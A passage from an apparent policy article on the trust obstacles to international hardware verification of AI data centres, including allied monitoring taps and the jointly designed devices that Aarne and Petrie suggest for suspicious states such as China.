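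American companies and officials would have to accept foreign equipment in their own data centres, and they might not. In June 2026 the US government cut off even its allies from Anthropic's best models. If it won't let British technicians attach a tap to an American server, it will struggle to persuade China that the tap is harmless.

China would not trust a device simply because American allies had approved it. Aarne and Petrie think very suspicious states may insist on a new design that all sides develop together, with a stated reason for every choice. A trial among partners could still show those states which attacks the design has to withstand, but only if the partners published the failures, including those their own intelligence services would rather keep secret.
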